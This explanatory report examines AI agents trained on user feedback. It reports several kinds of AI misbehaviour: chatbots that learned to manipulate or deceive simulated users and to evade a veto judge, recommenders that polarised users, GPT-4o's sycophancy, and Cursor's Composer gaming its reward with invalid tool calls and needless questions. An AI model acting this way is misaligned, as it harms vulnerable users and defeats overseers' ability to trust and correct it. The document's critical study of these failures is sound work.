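Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before answering, which it had not done in training. The model almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes proposed deceiving users for their own good. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its replies, so it is weak evidence of intent. But the result suggests that reading a model's stated reasons is a poor way to find manipulation.

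### Changing what the person wants

An agent can also increase its future reward by changing the person. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political articles in a row, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and earns a reward for every click. One simulated user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes simulated users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a rate of 75%. The researchers based this effect, in simplified form, on studies of social media users.

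If this user's tastes stayed the same, the recommender would get 12 clicks by showing 30 left-wing articles. If seeing seven right-wing articles raised the user's click rate on left-wing ones to 75%, the recommender could show those seven first and then 23 left-wing articles. It would get 0.7 clicks from the first seven and 17.25 from the other 23, for a total of about 18.

The trained recommender did something similar. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying whether the user was left-wing or right-wing, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposing side, and the rest showing articles the user now agreed with even more strongly. It mostly showed centrists what they already liked, since it had no way to polarise them. It used the same strategy on users it had not encountered in training.

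A much simpler recommender, which picked at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as much. Some of its success may have come from polarising people by accident, since a third of its random picks would come from the opposing side. Still, the learning algorithm arrived at the polarising strategy every time the researchers retrained it, although a less polarising one would have earned almost as much. The simulation shows that an agent can find and exploit such an effect if it exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people, because the researchers chose its strength themselves.

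Regret doesn't register the problem. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people's tastes move towards things they like and away from things they dislike. They describe a person's taste and an item as two arrows of length 1, p and q. The person's liking for the item is p · q, which ranges from −1 to 1. After the person consumes the item, their taste points in the direction of

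p + η(p · q)q

where η sets how easily the person is influenced. If η is 0.1 and the person's liking for an item starts at only 0.1, showing them that item 30 times raises it to 0.87, and 50 times raises it to more than 0.99. Total regret stays below a constant however long this goes on. A recommender can therefore look nearly perfect by picking almost anything the person doesn't dislike and repeating it until they love it. The model leaves out boredom, which would make this harder with real people.

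A company might also benefit from making people more predictable. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a hypothetical platform that predicts which users of a stress-reduction app are at high risk of mental illness. The platform's predictions would look more accurate if those users then got worse. The paper offers no evidence that any platform does this.

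Researchers still know little about how often agents change people's preferences outside simulations. For robots that adapt to their users, *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes emotional attachment that makes people more compliant, or distressed when the robot is no longer available. It traces unintended manipulation to feedback between the robot's behaviour and its model of the user, and describes the long-term consequences as underexplored.

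### The objection that the users were simulated

The most alarming results come from simulated users, who may be far easier to manipulate than real people. Williams and colleagues accept that real users would provide better evidence, but testing harmful advice on them would be expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that their conclusion holds even if only a small share of people resemble the simulated users, because the model learns to find them. They also cite Wen and colleagues' work with real evaluators as evidence that the incentive to manipulate exists outside simulations.

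The reply is convincing about whether such people exist. In a service with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people, and very likely more than that would sometimes reward a chatbot for supporting a bad decision. The reply is less convincing about whether a real system would learn to target them, because the simulated users reacted far more often than real ones do. If 2% of Meta's users were gameable and left hearts at the average rate, a million replies would yield only about 20 hearts from them. A large company can collect that many replies quickly, but the pattern would be much harder for the model to detect. Wen and colleagues' results don't resolve this question either, because their evaluators judged whether answers were correct and had no personal weakness for the model to target.

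### Penalising changes in what people want

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose rewarding a recommender for how well each item suits three sets of tastes: the user's current tastes, the tastes the user had at the start, and the tastes the user would have developed naturally. If a feed turns a keen gardener into a gambling enthusiast, gambling videos score well on current tastes but badly on the other two. The researchers approximate natural tastes as those a person would develop with a recommender that picks at random.

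They compared recommenders in a simulation. Higher numbers mean a better match.

| Recommender | Match with current tastes | Match with initial tastes | Match with natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Aims only at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Aims at long-term engagement, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty works well here, but it lowers engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would probably disagree. Real companies also can't observe tastes directly, so they would have to estimate them from past choices. In the simulation, these estimates were too favourable to the manipulative recommender, although they still ranked it below the penalised one.

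Deciding which changes in taste count as natural is also hard. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on their own. A recommender that relies on an old model of this person's tastes would keep showing them too little politics. Dean and Morgenstern design a recommender that keeps tastes almost exactly where they started if the catalogue is varied enough. But people learn and grow partly through what they read and watch, so a recommender that prevents all change would also do them a disservice.

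### Rewarding only short-term effects

An agent that isn't rewarded for people's later reactions has less incentive to change people now so that they respond better later. In the table above, the recommender that optimized only for the next choice shifted people's tastes less than the one with the long-term goal. It still shifted them in the same direction, because showing people what they are most likely to choose can itself change their tastes.

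This remedy doesn't stop an agent from fooling or pleasing people, which is rewarded immediately. The conversations in Williams and colleagues' experiments lasted only one or two exchanges. The remedy also rules out useful long-term goals, such as helping someone build a habit of brushing their teeth.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) warns that it isn't always obvious whether a system is short-sighted. Suppose engineers train every version of a recommender only on the next click, but keep whichever version has the most active users after a month. Choosing versions this way rewards long-term influence on users.

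### A second judge with a veto

Another idea is to have a separate judge remove harmful conversations before the agent learns from them. Williams and colleagues used a language model as the judge and tried several versions, including one given written principles and one that rated harm on a five-point scale. The judge often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Users would eventually have discovered a missing booking, but someone who decides to stay at home may never learn that the booking system failed. The judge missed many of these subtler replies. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the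 model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that got through.

Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did even less. Even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the data, the model remained harmful in the therapy setting but scored better on public safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

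### Feedback after the outcome is known

A chatbot can persuade a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but the claim doesn't change the television's actual resolution. Liang and colleagues therefore collect feedback after the customer has seen the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would mean letting people make bad purchases so the chatbot could learn, so they use a language model to simulate the customer's decision and its outcome. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the chatbot's claims can't influence the facts in it.

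In the shopping study, people rated the chatbot trained this way 3.69 out of 5 right after the conversation and 3.71 once they knew the outcome. Only 23% regretted their purchase, compared with 64% for the other chatbot. The training also made the model somewhat more truthful in areas unrelated to shopping.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture long-term, multi-stage consequences. Shopping is also an easy case, because anyone can check the resolution of a television. Hindsight is less useful when the agent has changed what the person wants. For example, someone made more extreme by a news feed will probably approve of it afterward.

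### Who pays for gameable feedback

When an agent's exploration annoys someone, that person usually gives a low score, which makes the agent less likely to repeat the action. This protection fails when the agent manipulates people into giving it high scores. The people it harms then look like the most satisfied users in the company's data, so if the company starts its investigations with the lowest ratings, it will review their cases last.

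The burden therefore falls on the people whose feedback is easiest to game. In the therapy experiment, these were people whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In Meta's test, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. This doesn't prove that anyone was harmed, but it means that training on hearts increases them most among people who come to the chatbot with emotional needs.

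Paid raters have some protection that users lack. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will score it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most raters share. Users, however, tell a chatbot about themselves, and a chatbot with memory can store what they say. A company that replaces paid raters with its users saves on wages, but gives the agent the information it needs to treat the most vulnerable users differently.

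## Incidents in online systems that learned from their users

Experiments with simulated users and paid evaluators suggest what can go wrong when people's reactions become the reward signal. A few companies have also described problems that arose with their own customers, though they decide how much to publish.

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from conversations on Twitter. Within a day, some users had led it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline and apologised. The company blamed a coordinated attack. Anyone on Twitter could see the messages, so the harm extended to people who had never talked to the bot. But Tay is a weaker example of harmful learning than its reputation suggests, because some of its worst messages came from a function that repeated what a user typed.

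### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The trial and error took place during training on this collected feedback, before users received the finished model, so it was not live exploration.

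The closest thing to live exploration was an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with those of other users. Those users were the subjects of an experiment with a whole policy. Everyone who got the update afterwards received a trained policy that OpenAI believed was an improvement.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together caused the problem. Besides the ratings, the update changed how the model used its memory of past chats and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and each of two changes adds 0.2 to the flattering reply's score. The honest reply still scores 0.1 higher with either change alone,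 but the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher when both are made.

OpenAI also tested the combined version, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The A/B test looked good because participants liked the new version. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments that would lead one to expect this. In one, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, yet they rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. In another, a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict, yet they trusted it more. An A/B test that measures approval or return visits would count both outcomes as successes.

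Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI's staff warned the company that the model was sycophantic. OpenAI writes that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Decoder, summarising an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had found the version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. The newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. In both accounts, OpenAI put the data from users ahead of the testers' doubts.

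The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, after public complaints and two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began to restore the earlier version. This took about 24 hours, so some people had the sycophantic version for up to five days.

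OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would announce small updates; it had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle. For some releases, it planned extra testing with volunteers. This testing would do the most to change who is harmed by a bad version, because volunteers would encounter it before anyone else. None of the promised changes removes thumbs ratings from the reward.

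### Later evidence of harm

Some people were in trouble before the update, so it is hard to tell how much harm it did. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Restoring the earlier version could not have fixed whatever caused those cases.

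In November 2025, lawyers filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and one minor, four of whom had died by suicide. According to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese website on corporate wrongdoing that cites the Associated Press, the plaintiffs say OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. The complaint about an early release appears to concern GPT-4o in general, which launched in May 2024, almost a year before the update, so a verdict for the plaintiffs may not establish what effect training on thumbs ratings had. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

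Users' accounts are mixed. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 9.5% of the discussions analysed contained serious concerns about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some people worried that constant validation encouraged users to cut off friends and relatives. Others lost motivation when they realised their confidence in their work had rested on flattery. But some valued the chatbot as an accessible form of therapy, so withdrawing a sycophantic version can also leave some users worse off.

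In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the post-rollback version of GPT-4o with its successor, GPT-5. Another language model played the user in 14 scenarios, some involving conspiracy theories and others signs of psychosis or mania. Each conversation ran for 20 turns, and two people scored every reply for sycophancy, reinforcement of delusions and similar faults. In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o scored three times as high on these faults as GPT-5. GPT-5 still flattered the simulated user and rarely pushed back.

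The audit also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check what users experience. Most researchers test models through a separate interface for programmers, where GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of the harmful behaviour as it did in ChatGPT. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated a test through that interface two months later, the result had completely reversed. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore use today's models to reconstruct what people encountered during those days in April 2025.

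### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor comes much closer to live exploration with Composer, its coding agent, which edits files and runs commands for a programmer. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, the company described this "real-time RL" in March 2026. Jackson and colleagues explain that each cycle takes about five hours. In that time, Cursor turns users' reactions to the current version into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the result.

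Cursor trains on live users mainly because a simulator can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well but is much worse at reproducing how the programmer behaves. It updates the model quickly because training works best on reactions to the version that Cursor is about to adjust, and old data make the model more likely to overdo a behaviour that once earned rewards.

In their earlier post on Cursor's suggestion model, Jackson and colleagues describe this family of algorithms as letting the policy "behave randomly" and reinforcing what works. Much of the variation would remain if Cursor stopped training, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Cursor also tries out whole policies on its users, which is a stronger reason to call its training exploration.

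An A/B test on Composer 1.5 found that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor doesn't give the original rates. If the change is relative and one message in ten had been a dissatisfied follow-up, users sent about three fewer of them per 1,000 messages.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores during training. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure is worth −1, and the agent has a one-in-five chance of completing a task. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call carries no penalty. Composer came to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which would have affected people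 with difficult requests. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the second incident, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward never made it worthwhile for Composer to stop asking and start editing. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

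### Do users make exploits easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any flaw in how the company collects reactions or converts them into rewards can become a shortcut. But they argue that it also makes exploits easier to catch. In a simulator, cheating just produces a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object, which makes each exploit "essentially a bug report".

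A programmer whose task fails because of a broken tool call has good reason to complain, and a five-hour cycle lets the company ship a fix quickly. But training had reinforced both broken tool calls and needless questions, so the reward must have failed to penalize them. Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught the needless questions, which an individual programmer might easily have mistaken for diligence. They don't say how they found the broken calls.

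Developers can also catch such behaviour in simulation, without harming anyone's work. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a later model in imitations of real coding sessions. The team noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to use only the terminal instead of its other tools. The team says it adds extra rewards to the training when it finds behaviour like this.

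With live training, customers encounter an exploit before engineers can fix it. If engineers need three days to recognise a downward trend in editing, users may have received up to 14 new versions by then. Cursor's argument is therefore most convincing for faults that annoy people immediately. It fails when people like the fault, as they did with GPT-4o, because their positive reactions hide the problem.

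Composer's users usually respond to its actions within an hour. Cursor expects future agents to work alone for several hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because people would judge a finished result. But a bad habit would waste more of each person's time before anyone could react to it. Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, and a fault in one of those would be harder to spot in figures for all users.

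### What users can refuse

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on users' code, their prompts and what they do in the editor unless they turn on Privacy Mode. Cursor's *Privacy and data* says the mode is on by default for teams. Individuals choose when they create an account and can allow training by accident, as Martisiute (2026) admits doing in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*.

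Privacy Mode controls what happens to a person's data, but Cursor doesn't say on either of its pages that it changes which version of the model the person gets. A programmer who opts out therefore stops being a trainer but may still get a version that asks too many questions.

Chatbots offer similar choices. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) explains how to opt out for six of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ChatGPT users can turn off a setting or file a request, but opting out doesn't affect data the company has already used, according to *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (The AI Downside, 2026). In an online discussion in September 2026, some users said the setting had turned back on after an app update or a change of plan, while several in the EU said theirs had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects people's choices.

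Business customers usually don't have to opt out of training. OpenAI doesn't train on their conversations by default, and Anthropic's *Data policies* set out the same rule for its commercial users, while consumers have a setting to check. Companies have secrets to protect and lawyers who can insist on this. As a result, many of the conversations used for training come from individuals, including people who pay for their own subscriptions.

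Data terms are sometimes missing or hard to find. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing* that in August 2026 Cursor turned on its new code-hosting service, Origin, by default for paid plans without publishing data terms for it. A paying user of Google's coding tool Antigravity wrote in a forum post, *Antigravity data training opt out*, that they could not find any way to opt out of training. According to the terms quoted there, users can email Google to request that their recorded interactions be deleted.

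Stored training data can also harm the people who supplied it. In autumn 2026, an attacker copied records of coding sessions that Cursor had shared with a supplier, mostly from 2025 and all from users without Privacy Mode. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says the records came from fewer than 0.05% of those users, but a few contained passwords or keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used them to get further into the company's tools, then planted a malicious extension. Up to 5,000 people may have downloaded it, possibly including some who had never allowed Cursor to train on their activity.

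### What the reports leave out

OpenAI has said only that a small number of people took part in the A/B test, and it has not said how many used the sycophantic version after its release. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to figures that Kirgis and colleagues cite. If 300 million people used the April version, which is only a guess, it would have seriously harmed 300 people at a rate of one in a million, or 30,000 at a rate of one in 10,000. Without a count of users or a follow-up study, both figures are compatible with what OpenAI has published.

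Jackson and colleagues don't say how long either exploit lasted, how many programmers received the affected versions, or how much work those people lost. Neither they nor OpenAI mentions compensating anyone, for example by refunding subscribers whose requests ended in a broken tool call, or telling people individually what had happened.

Cursor was much more exact about the theft. It published the share of users affected and the number of hours the malicious extension was available, and says it notified each affected person directly. It could describe an exploit as exactly if it knew which versions had the fault, how long each was in use and who received them. A company that tracks its model's editing rate from one version to the next probably already has most of this information.

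## When training an agent counts as research on human subjects

A university that wanted to run such tests on the public would normally have to explain the risks to an ethics board first. In the United States, the principles behind these boards come from *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979 for what is now the Department of Health and Human Services.

The first principle, respect for persons, means letting people decide for themselves, with adequate information, whether to take part, and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets its benefits. The commission's example is the nineteenth-century hospital, where poor patients on the wards served as research subjects and private patients got most of the improved care. Similarly,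 early users of a learning agent bear the burdens of training that benefits later users, though usually much less is at stake.

The commission also separated research from practice. A doctor who gives a treatment solely to help the patient, with a reasonable expectation of success, is practising medicine. Research is designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge. This distinction only partly resembles the one between the action an agent rates best and an exploratory action. The commission did not consider trying something new to be research in itself, and what a household robot learns about one family's cupboards adds little to general knowledge.

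### The two tests of the Common Rule

The Common Rule is the federal regulation that turns these principles into duties. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) explains its two tests. The activity must be a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The investigator must also obtain information about a living person, either by dealing with that person and using what they learn, or by using private information that identifies the person. If both tests are met, the study must go to an institutional review board (IRB) before it starts. Many low-risk studies are exempt from full review, but the board, not the researcher, decides which ones.

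Neither test depends on whether the person is in danger. A volunteer who stands next to an exploring robot arm could break a finger. But if the researchers record only how often the arm succeeds, they collect no information about the volunteer, so on a strict reading the volunteer is not a subject. Many boards would probably want to review the study anyway.

| Person | Meant to yield general knowledge? | Information about the person? | Does the rule apply? |
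|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer in a university study of robot teaching | Yes | Yes, if researchers study how people teach | Usually |
| Paid rater | Yes, if the ratings serve a research paper | Disputed | Depends on the board and the funding |
| Supervisor employed by a company | Rarely | Only if someone studies the supervisor | Rarely |
| Product user whose clicks train a model | Sometimes | Usually | Not if a private company acts alone with its own money |

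The people who taught the robot Simon about paper shapes were clearly subjects, because the researchers analysed how they taught and what they thought of the robot's questions. The eight people whose corrections the Q-OIL researchers compared with a near-optimal policy were also subjects. A company supervisor may do the same work, but if the takeovers only train the robot, the information is about the robot's mistakes. The supervisor's protection then has to come from employment and workplace safety law.

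When the rule doesn't protect product users, the reason is usually its scope. In June 2026, it still covered research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, according to *Title 28* in the eCFR, the official online edition of US regulations. Institutions can also agree to follow it. A private company with neither federal funding nor such an agreement can let an agent explore on its customers without asking a board, unless another law applies, such as the federal rules for trials of drugs and medical devices.

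Two identical apps can therefore face different rules. An app that assigns messages to people to measure the effect on their toothbrushing fits the definition of a clinical trial in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), which includes behavioural outcomes related to health. The app needs review if a federal grant funds it, but might not if it belongs to a start-up with private investors.

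A university's involvement doesn't always mean that people are asked for consent either. In *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability*, researchers tested advertisements for COVID-19 vaccination in six countries. The IRB of the University of Texas at Austin ruled the study exempt. The researchers did not seek consent, on the grounds that Meta handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only totals.

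Asking for consent to every test would itself be a burden. The research ethicist Michelle Meyer reports in *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study* that a user of the search engine Bing takes part in about 15 experiments on any given day. If each consent form took two minutes, that user would spend half an hour a day on them.

### Whether paid raters are subjects

Whether paid raters count as human subjects depends on what it means for research to be "about" a person. Whittier College's review board tells researchers that interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not count as research on human subjects, because the questions concern the menus. Loyola University's board counts any project in which researchers interact with people and publish the data.

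Kaushik and colleagues side with the narrower reading. If researchers hire two groups of crowdworkers to write questions under different conditions and compare the groups, the workers are subjects. If the workers only label the parts of speech in a text, they provide information that isn't about themselves. Researchers sometimes do this labelling themselves, and nobody considers them subjects of their own research. Kaushik and colleagues argue that crowdworkers who do the same task are extra members of the research team. Otherwise, every research assistant who gives information to a colleague would be a subject too.

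This argument is convincing for tasks with a right answer, but less convincing for the ratings that train a chatbot. When a rater picks the nicer of two replies, the reward model learns something about what people like, and a model tailored to one person learns what that person likes. A researcher could rate the replies instead, but the data would then reflect the researcher's tastes. Even if the argument holds, the work can still harm the people who do it. Kaushik and colleagues mention crowdworkers who had to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and want labour law to protect such workers where research rules don't.

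They also found a loophole. One team can collect data from crowdworkers and publish it with anonymous worker numbers, without analysing the workers. Another team can download the data and study the workers without interacting with them. Perhaps neither project needs review, although a single project that did both would. This has already happened with datasets for training language models. Researchers used the worker numbers to test whether models trained on some workers' writing also worked on other workers' writing, and trained a model to predict who had written what.

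A robotics lab could do the same by publishing recordings of its supervisors' takeovers, which another lab then analyzes for signs of fatigue. Anonymity protects the supervisors' privacy in the second project, but by then nobody can review how the first lab treated them. Kaushik and colleagues propose that releasing such data should count as using it. They also want boards to review related studies together, because one team could split its own work into two applications.

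### What researchers report about participants

Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 papers using crowdworkers at leading language-processing conferences from 2015 to 2020. Only 14 mentioned that an ethics board had reviewed or exempted the work. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) examined two general AI conferences, where about 9% of papers collected new data from people. The table gives the share of those papers that reported each practice.

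| Practice reported | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | AAAI, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics review | 53.6% | 9.9% |
| Consent | 43.8% | 2.6% |
| Payment | 33.6% | 19.5% |

McKee used a language model to classify the papers, so individual classifications may be wrong. Some researchers surely also obtained consent without mentioning it. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for robot learning, where participants are more likely to get hurt.

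NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist. Authors who worked with participants must state whether the paper includes the instructions and pay details, whether it describes the risks and whether participants knew of them, and whether a review board approved the work. They may answer no if they explain why. The checklist may be one reason for the higher figures at NeurIPS, but almost half of the relevant papers still didn't report a review.

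McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, adds accountability to the three Belmont principles, because companies have commercial interests in the results and far more money and legal expertise than the participants. McKee recommends paying people for the time they spent if they withdraw, and telling them what kind of system they are helping to build. Researchers should also be careful about recruiting their own company's employees, who may find it hard to refuse. The same caution applies when a manager asks supervisors to volunteer to stand near a new robot.

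Some companies, including Microsoft Research in 2013 and Google DeepMind in 2019, have set up their own review bodies. These can catch problems that no law requires anyone to look for. But McKee says that reviewers should have no financial interest in the outcome, a condition that employees with company shares would struggle to meet.

### The Facebook emotion experiment

To find out whether emotions spread between friends online, Facebook changed what some of its users saw from 11 to 18 January 2012. The journal PNAS published the results in June 2014. After public criticism, the journal added a statement by its editor-in-chief, Verma, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

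The sample was 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. For one group, software hid some friends' posts that contained a positive word, and for another, some that contained a negative word. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user's ID number, of being hidden when the user loaded the News Feed. It could still appear on another visit, and it stayed on the friend's own page.

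Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar number of posts at random. Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts, so someone who lost 10% of positive posts had to be compared with someone who lost 4.68% of all posts. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted something during the week.

When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own writing fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06 points. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Participants wrote about 200 words each on average, so this effect amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people.

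That is tiny, but it is an average of words, not a measure of how people felt. It would look the same whether nobody suffered or a few people who were already depressed had a much worse week. The published paper reports no follow-up of individuals.

Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, who designed the study, wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened an account. For consent, the Belmont commission required information, comprehension and a voluntary choice. People learn nothing about a particular experiment from a general policy, and they can't withdraw from a study they don't know about.

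Cornell University's board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted the experiment for its own purposes. Yet two of the three designers, Guillory and Hancock, were at Cornell at the time. Kramer, of Facebook, ran the experiment and analysed the data. The case resembles the loophole that Kaushik and colleagues later described, in which work is divided between an institution that follows the Common Rule and one that doesn't have to.

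Verma confirmed that Facebook did not have to follow the rule and that the rule did not forbid using Facebook's data. PNAS asks its authors to follow the rule, but its editors had considered the paper appropriate to publish. Verma still called it "a matter of concern" that Facebook's methods may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

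### When the system designs its own experiments

Facebook's test at least had a plan that a board could have read, with two filters, fixed probabilities and an end date. Bird and colleagues argued in 2016 that systems which experiment autonomously carry distinct risks, and that some of the usual remedies are harder to apply to them. They interpret the Belmont principles as protecting users' autonomy, minimising the risk to users and distributing that risk fairly. All three are harder to check when software chooses the experiments.

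A bandit algorithm already makes part of the plan unpredictable. Huang and Weinstein (2025) explain in *Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform* that in an ordinary A/B test, engineers at the delivery company fix the number of users and each version's share in advance, and must then keep showing people the worse version until the planned end. A bandit can move users to the better version sooner. If 10,000 people take part, an even split gives 5,000 the worse version, whereas a bandit might give it to 1,000.

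Fewer people then get a bad version, but a reviewer can't know beforehand who they will be. If the algorithm uses personal features, those people may turn out to be mostly elderly or mostly poor, even though nobody chose them for that reason. A board could still ask for limits on each group's share of the bad versions.

There can also be too many versions to review. If an app's messages have five features with four options each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible messages, which a reviewer could read in 17 hours at one minute each. If a language model writes the messages freely, no complete list exists until users have received them. The policy also keeps changing. An agent that updates every five hours, as Cursor's can, could go through 144 versions between a board's monthly meetings.

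US rules provide for research without a settled plan, in a section of eCFR's *Title 45* on proposals "lacking definite plans for involvement of human subjects". An agency can fund such a project before a board has reviewed it, but the board must approve the plans before anyone takes part. This procedure relies on definite plans being made eventually, but there may never be any for an agent that explores.

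### The case for testing without consent

Meyer (2015) argues, in reply to critics of corporate experiments, that testing A against B without consent can be more ethical than imposing A on everyone based on intuition. People in the test are no less free than they would be under an untested policy, and the experimenter learns which option is better.

The education company Pearson drew criticism for randomly assigning schools to software with or without encouraging messages for students. Students who didn't see the messages attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have given everyone the worse version, and probably nobody would have complained.

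*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) examined this reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one, participants read about a hospital director who wants to prevent deadly infections by printing safety steps on doctors' badges or on posters. They rated the badges 3.93 out of 5 for appropriateness and the posters 4.35, but an experiment comparing the two only 2.74. In four of the studies, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had informed the people affected or asked for their consent. Fewer than 1% said this about the untested policies, although those policies gave people no more choice.

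*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dessert picked at random from one with dairy and one with peanuts is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody minds experiments. In the 2019 studies, different people rated each option, so the averages could hide this. In a scenario about the design of autonomous vehicles, 11.5% objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to the test. If no one objected to both policies, 30.5% would have reason to object to the test. Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven scenarios by pairing participants' answers, and found that people rated experiments no lower than the worse of the two policies.

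The hospital scenario was not among the seven. Dietvorst and colleagues object that in it, only the director who runs the experiment knows of two ways to save lives and withholds one from some patients for no stated reason.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, concluded that some people object to an experiment comparing two options even when they approve of both. Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, disagreed. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, point out that Mažar's team reproduced the original result exactly and failed to find it only in new versions that changed many details at once. Aversion to experiments therefore seems real in some situations, but nobody knows how common it is.

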